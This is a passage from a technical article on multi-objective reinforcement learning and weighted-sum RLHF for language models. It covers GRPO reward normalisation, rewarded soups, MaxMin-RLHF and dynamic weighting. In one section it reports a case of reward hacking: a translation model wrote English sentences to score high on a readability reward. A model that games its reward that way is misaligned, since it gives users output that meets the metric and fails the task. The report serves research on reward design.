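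| 2 | (1, −2, 8) | 808 | 33 | 1 |
| 3 | (4, 3, 8) | 843 | 47 | 9 |
| 4 | (5, 3, 2) | 253 | 26 | 8.5 |

Actions 2 and 3 tie on the third value, and action 3 is better on the first, so action 3 is the ethical choice. All three sets of weights select it, even the last, which gives the smallest weight to the value with the highest priority. The last set still selects action 3 because that action beats actions 1 and 4 by at least 6 points on the third value and loses at most 1 point on each of the others. Anyone who read priorities from these weights would get them backwards, and an algorithm that inferred weights from this agent's choices could not tell a strict order from an ordinary trade-off.

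Small weights also leave little room for error. Action 3 wins by 35 points with the first set of weights but by only 0.25 with the last, where an agent that slightly misjudged the rewards could choose wrongly. The proof guarantees that optimal policies are ethical, but it does not cover an agent that has not finished learning.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrate the method on an autonomous car with the values of safety, achievement and comfort. Once they had computed the weights, an agent using ordinary Q-learning learned to drive in line with the chosen order of values. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing this order changes the car's behaviour. The society study took its Multivalued Car problem from this work.

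The guarantee holds only for the rewards as specified. If the safety reward covered pedestrians but not cyclists, the method would still find weights that put safety first, and the car could still endanger cyclists. The computation needed to find the weights also grows exponentially with the number of values, though the 2023 paper by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues reports results in under five hours for artificial environments with up to seven objectives and almost a million states.

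## Experiments with language models trained on several rewards

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues could calculate weights with a guarantee because they knew the rewards and could solve the whole problem. Designers of language models can't, because they have no formula for a helpful reply and the model chooses among far more replies than anyone could list. They still train models on weighted sums of several rewards, and some of them attribute disappointing results to the weighted sum.

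### From one reward model to several

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with people comparing pairs of replies to the same prompt. The designer trains a reward model, a network that scores replies, to predict people's choices using the Bradley–Terry formula. The designer then trains the language model to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for differing from the starting model.

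Training becomes multi-objective when there are several reward models. Vamplew and colleagues describe one system with separate reward models for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness, another that covers harmfulness, helpfulness and humour, and a third with 19 objectives. The usual method adds the scores with fixed weights. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply and $\mathbf{r}$ the vector of scores, the language model π maximises

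$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty matters because a reward model is only a proxy for people's judgement. It can give high scores to strange text unlike anything people compared.

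A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The only randomness comes from the model's own choices, so the whole reply can be treated as a single action, which makes the problem much easier to analyse.

### The best policy for given weights

For a fixed prompt, let

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y) = \frac{1}{Z_{\mathbf{w}}}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

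where $Z_{\mathbf{w}}$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this equation for $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$\beta \log Z_{\mathbf{w}} - \beta\, \text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathbf{w}}\right).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the only optimum. Jiang and colleagues state the same formula for one-step choices. They also prove that if each objective includes the penalty, every Pareto-optimal policy is the optimum for some weights.

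The formula shows how the combined policy relates to the policies for each reward alone. Let $\pi_i$ be the optimum when reward $i$ has all the weight. If the weights sum to 1, multiplying these policies together with the weights as exponents gives

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

so the combined optimum is proportional to a weighted geometric mean of the single-reward optima. A coin toss between two models is an arithmetic mean, which keeps every reply that either model likes. In a geometric mean, a reply that one of the models almost never gives becomes rare.

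### Balanced averages, one-sided replies

Suppose a model can answer a risky medical question in three ways, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The starting model gives each reply a probability of one third, the rewards have equal weights and β = 0.1. The exponents in the formula are then 5, 5 and 4. The last column replaces the weighted sum with the smaller of each reply's two rewards:

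| Reply | Rewards | Probability with equal weights | Probability when the smaller reward is the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | (1, 0) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Refusal | (0, 1) | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Cautious partial answer | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Average of each reward | | 0.48 | 0.40 |

With equal weights, the average scores look balanced, but 84% of the replies are one-sided, which a designer who looked only at the averages would not notice. This result is good if the averages are what matters (SER), but bad if each user should get a balanced reply (ESR). No weights can make the partial answer the most likely reply.

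Scoring each reply by its smaller reward solves the problem but lowers the averages. In many sequential tasks, such a score requires the agent to remember its past rewards. A language model needs no separate record of them, because the reward models evaluate the finished reply and the text serves as the memory. Designers can therefore use standard algorithms with non-linear scores of single replies.

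Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, as others often do, that fixed weights provably miss non-convex parts of the Pareto front. They consider this critical for language models, whose objectives depend on the network's parameters in a non-convex way. But language models choose their outputs at random, and when that random choice is unrestricted, the front has no non-convex parts.

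If fixed weights miss a good trade-off, the cause must lie elsewhere. The network may be unable to represent the best policy, particularly if the designer trains only a small number of added parameters. Training may stop too early or favor whichever reward is easiest to improve. Or people may want the rewards balanced in every reply. These causes call for different remedies, so experiments need to distinguish between them.

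### Averaging models: rewarded soups

The formula gives a different policy for every set of weights, and training a large model for each would be expensive. In 2023 Alexandre Ramé and his co-authors proposed a shortcut called rewarded soups. As Vamplew and colleagues describe it, the designer fine-tunes one copy of a model for each reward, then averages the copies' parameters using the user's weights. For a user with different priorities, the designer averages the same copies again with new weights and doesn't need to train anything further.

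The geometric mean suggests why this might work. Suppose the log-probability of each reply were a linear function of the parameters θ, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1:

$$\log \pi_{\theta}(y) = \theta \cdot \phi(y) - \log Z_{\theta}$$

Averaging the parameters of the single-reward optima would then average their log-probabilities, which gives exactly the geometric mean. Real networks are not linear in this way, but they may be close to it if fine-tuning changes the parameters very little.

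Jiang and colleagues tested soups in 2026 on summaries of Reddit posts. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with one reward model for the quality of a summary and another for its faithfulness to the post. Soups reached a hypervolume of only 0.75, against 3.76 for models trained separately with evenly spaced weights and 4.03 with weights chosen by SURF. The last two figures have standard deviations of over 0.3, so it isn't clear which of those two methods did better. The test covered only one model and one task, and the measurements used only 64 prompts at a time.

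A later approach trains a single model that takes the user's weights as input. Vamplew and colleagues cite a 2024 example that handles three properties of summaries. They still think large numbers of objectives may require innovations like averaging parameters, because training a separate model for each trade-off quickly becomes impractical.

### The worst-off group: MaxMin-RLHF

The rewards can represent the preferences of different groups of people instead of qualities of a reply. In 2024 Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF for users with diverse preferences. It trains the model to maximize the average reward of the worst-off group, which is called a maximin objective.

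This looks like an alternative to a weighted sum, but with the KL penalty it amounts to a way of choosing the weights. The penalised objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, so a standard minimax theorem allows the two optimisations to change places:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_i \left( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i] - \beta\, \text{KL} \right) = \min_{\mathbf{w}} \max_{\pi} \left( \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathbf{r}] - \beta\, \text{KL} \right)$$

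The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Each set of weights has only one optimal policy, so the maximin policy is the optimal policy for the weights that solve the right-hand side. Suppose two groups score the three medical replies (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.2), with the second group's scores on a scale half as large. With equal weights and β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the groups average scores of 0.87 and 0.06. The maximin policy gives both groups about 0.32, and it is optimal when the first group has about 28% of the weight.

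The result depends on whether the groups' scores are comparable. If the second group's scores are lower only because its reward model uses a smaller scale, the maximin policy favours that group for no good reason. Vamplew and colleagues mention the Nash welfare function as an alternative. It multiplies everyone's utilities, so it ranks policies the same way whatever the scale of each person's utility. Another alternative, the generalised Gini function, sorts people from worst-off to best-off and gives larger weights to the worse-off.

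Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, describes a later version from 2025 that draws on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. At each step, the method compares the current reward vector with a target set and moves the policy towards that set. Paxton warns that the theorem's guarantee does not carry over to neural networks, because it requires a convex target set and exact best responses, while designers train networks with estimates of the rewards. Widely used RLHF systems do not use this method.

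All these methods need data on what different people want. Vamplew and colleagues call the shortage of suitable feedback a significant obstacle. They describe PRISM, a dataset whose participants rate replies on qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity and also report how important each quality is to them. Such data would suit a model with shared objectives and personal weights, but all the conversations are in English and the participants are online workers.

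### Normalisation changes the weights

Even a designer who has chosen the weights may end up training the model on different ones. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training algorithm, samples a group of replies to each prompt and compares them with each other. It adds up the weighted rewards of each reply to get a score $s$, and calculates the advantage

$$A = \frac{s - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)},$$

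using the mean and standard deviation within the group. As in PPO, training makes replies with positive advantages more likely.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward with a larger spread has more influence on this advantage. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. The MO-GRPO method normalises each reward separately before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

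One experiment compared GRPO with MO-GRPO on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. After training with GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's average readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote an English sentence instead of a Japanese one and scored 0.99 for readability. With MO-GRPO, its readability score was 0.69 and its accuracy score was 0.66.

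GRPO did better than MO-GRPO at the task the designers had specified, because the equally weighted sum of the two scores was 1.50 with GRPO and 1.35 with MO-GRPO. Ichihara and colleagues nevertheless call GRPO's behaviour reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a reward. The failure came from a readability measure on which English text scores highly and from weights that let readability make up for lost accuracy.

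The main measure of success was how often GPT-4o-mini, another language model, preferred the trained model's translation to the untrained model's. Llama won 69% of these comparisons after training with MO-GRPO and 36% after training with GRPO. Qwen2.5-3B won 89% after training with MO-GRPO, although its scores for accuracy and readability were almost the same as before training. GPT-4o-mini was evidently responding to something that the two rewards do not measure, and without human ratings it is unclear whether readers would agree.

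Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, work out which weights each method really applies. GRPO divides the whole sum by one number, so the ratios between the weights on the original rewards stay as the designer chose them. Normalising each reward first divides its weight by its standard deviation:

$$w_k \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}$$

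The exchange rate between rewards varies from prompt to prompt because $\sigma_k$ does. Suppose the model writes 16 replies, of which one is correct and eight are short. The standard deviations are about 0.25 for correctness and 0.52 for shortness, so a correct answer counts about twice as much as a short one even if the designer chose equal weights. On a prompt where half the replies are correct and half are short, the two count equally.

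Normalising each reward separately is useful when the original scales are arbitrary. *Two is better than one* (2026) describes a system that combines two rewards. One is a vote among answers, scored from 0 to 1, and the other is a measure of the model's confidence, whose scale depends on the size of its vocabulary. When the system added the rewards before normalising, confidence outweighed the vote in the training signal by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy fell. But if the designer chose the weights as exchange rates between meaningful quantities, separate normalisation overrides that choice.

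Correlation between rewards also affects how closely the summed signal follows each one. Suppose accuracy and length have weights of 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.8. After each reward is normalised separately, the covariance of the summed signal with accuracy is 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.24, and with length it is 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. The signal follows both almost equally because short replies are usually also accurate. Olaleye and colleagues note that this is a distortion only if the weights are meant to apply to the part of each reward that the others do not share. If the weights are exchange rates between the original rewards, no correction for correlation is needed.

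Their own method removes the correlations before adding the rewards, which can make a weight negative. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens when the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics test where the two rewards were almost identical, training drove the reward for correct formatting down from 0.67 to 0.13. When they trained a small model on three rewards to use software tools, the method gave a higher training reward than separate normalisation in all seven runs, but slightly lower accuracy on new problems. A higher training reward is therefore weak evidence that a way of combining rewards produces a better model.

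### When one reward is easier than another

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) criticise GRPO for discarding information. Suppose a model writes two replies, each of which can pass or fail two tests. If one reply fails both tests and the other passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the better reply passes both tests, although that is a bigger improvement. GDPO normalises each reward within the group, adds the results for each reply, and then normalises the totals across the whole batch. Before this last step, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 in the first case but −1.41 and 1.41 in the second.

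*BalCapRL* (2026), on image captions, points out that GRPO also treats replies the same when their rewards differ but have the same weighted sum. This is not a problem if the weights match how the user would trade one reward against another.

In practice, GDPO often worked better than GRPO. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, its average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The share of correctly formatted replies was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. They also trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. On the AIME competition problems, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO. On another set of competition problems, however, Qwen3-4B scored 84.3% with GDPO and 85.2% with GRPO.

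In their most informative experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong replies on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. They attribute this to the length limit being much easier to satisfy than correctness. In a training run with equal weights, the model met the limit almost perfectly within the first 100 steps, while correctness dropped and recovered only later.

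A model that cannot solve a problem can still collect the length reward by giving a short wrong answer. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a conditioned reward, which counts length only if the answer is correct:

| Reply | Plain sum | Sum with conditioned length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

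No weighted sum of correctness and length can produce the ranking in the last column. Ranking short correct answers above long correct ones requires a positive weight on length, but treating short and long wrong answers alike requires a weight of zero. The conditioned reward scores each reply non-linearly, rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct.

With this change, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7% on AIME, while the share of overlong replies grew from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before any training, the model had scored 55.4%, with 85.6% of its replies over the limit. The effect of the weights also became more predictable, with lower weights on the conditioned reward steadily increasing the number of long replies. The plain sum apparently failed because it expressed the wrong preference, which a better optimiser or a finer choice of weights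 would not have corrected.

### Changing the weights during training

Some researchers keep the weighted sum but let an algorithm adjust the weights as the model learns. Lu and colleagues tested two such methods, mainly by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. Simple rules scored each reply 0 or 1 on each of accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They compared these methods with training under three sets of fixed weights, which put 50%, 33% and 25% of the weight on accuracy and divided the rest about equally between conciseness and clarity.

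One method, for designers who already have weights in mind, checks after each training step whether the model has extended the Pareto front found so far. If it has, the method multiplies the whole reward by a larger factor in the next step. The ratios between the weights stay the same, so the method cannot reveal a trade-off that the weights rule out. GRPO's standard formula also cancels any factor that all replies to a prompt share. Results with GRPO were mixed. With the weights that favour efficiency, for example, accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.0%, but replies grew from 650 to 731 tokens.

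The other method needs no weights from the user beyond a starting point. For each objective, it calculates

$$I_i = \nabla J_i \cdot \sum_k \nabla J_k,$$

where $\nabla J_i$ is the direction in which changing the parameters improves objective $i$ fastest. The method raises the weights of objectives with a high $I_i$, which still have much to gain or whose improvement also helps the others. In the experiment, the weight on conciseness fell to about 0.2, and accuracy received most of the difference.

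Lu and colleagues report that this method outperforms fixed weights. Their results with GRPO, which average over the best versions of the model saved during training, allow a further comparison. The two columns come from separate experiments with different training settings:

| Weights | Constant learning rate: accuracy, tokens, clarity | Decaying learning rate, almost no clipping: accuracy, tokens, clarity |
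|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring accuracy | 83.2%, 701, 0.96 | 83.6%, 831, 0.95 |
| Fixed, equal | 83.2%, 687, 0.94 | 83.0%, 861, 0.96 |
| Fixed, favouring efficiency | 83.7%, 650, 0.97 | 83.5%, 842, 0.95 |
| Adjusted by gradients | | 83.6%, 650, 0.98 |

In the right-hand column, adjusting the weights shortened the replies by about 180 tokens with no loss of accuracy, but fixed weights achieved almost the same result with a constant learning rate. The training settings affected length more than the choice among the three fixed weightings. In the right-hand column, the weights that favour accuracy even gave shorter replies than those that favour efficiency. These results suggest that adjusting the weights made up for a difficulty in training, but they do not show that fixed weights were unable to reach the trade-off.

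An experiment could show that only by finding a policy that beats every random mixture of the policies trained with fixed weights. Testing three sets of weights doesn't rule out that another set would do as well, and Lu and colleagues compare their method with single models, not mixtures.

The gradient method also doesn't necessarily lead into a dent when there is one. The robot described earlier turns left with the same probability $x$ on both of its turns and has a return vector of $(x^2, (1-x)^2)$. At $x = 0.6$ the derivatives are 1.2 and −0.8, which add up to 0.4, so the two values of $I_i$ are 0.48 and −0.32. The method therefore raises the weight on left turns and pushes the robot towards always turning left, which fixed weights can also produce.

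He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, propose an algorithm called PAMA. It builds on an older method that finds the shortest weighted combination of the objectives' gradients. If this combination is not zero, it gives a direction that improves every objective. Calculating it for billions of parameters takes a great deal of computation, so PAMA works with the advantages instead, first replacing negative ones with zero.

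The resulting formula sets the combined advantage to the smallest of an action's advantages if they are all positive, and to zero otherwise. If the algorithm applies this formula to each reply separately, it reinforces only replies that are better than average on every objective. It can therefore miss changes that would improve every objective. When the three medical replies are equally likely, both rewards average 0.467, and no reply beats this average on both. The policy would not change, although dropping the partial answer would raise both averages to 0.5.

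He and Maghsudi prove that, under certain conditions, PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, where some weighted combination of the objectives' gradients is zero. They describe this as a point where no objective can improve without harming another, but that is guaranteed only to first order, for small changes to the model. The robot that turns left half the time is at such a point, yet tossing a coin to choose between two separately trained robots would do better on both objectives. The guarantee also doesn't determine which trade-off the model ends up with.

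The experimental evidence on PAMA conflicts. He and Maghsudi tested it on models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters and rewards such as harmlessness, humour, sentiment and length. With the smallest model, over eight runs, PAMA produced both more positive film reviews and better length scores than a fixed weighted sum. When Lu and colleagues tested PAMA on mathematics problems, it reached only 34% to 38% accuracy, compared with 76% to 84% for fixed weights. The poor result may reflect the change of task or their implementation, which they had to write themselves because the original code was not public.

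Adjusting the weights also helped less when the objectives conflicted. For Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, Lu and colleagues found that shorter replies were consistently less accurate, and their methods brought limited gains. They suggest that these models may lack the capacity to learn both objectives, and they leave the question of which should take priority to future work.
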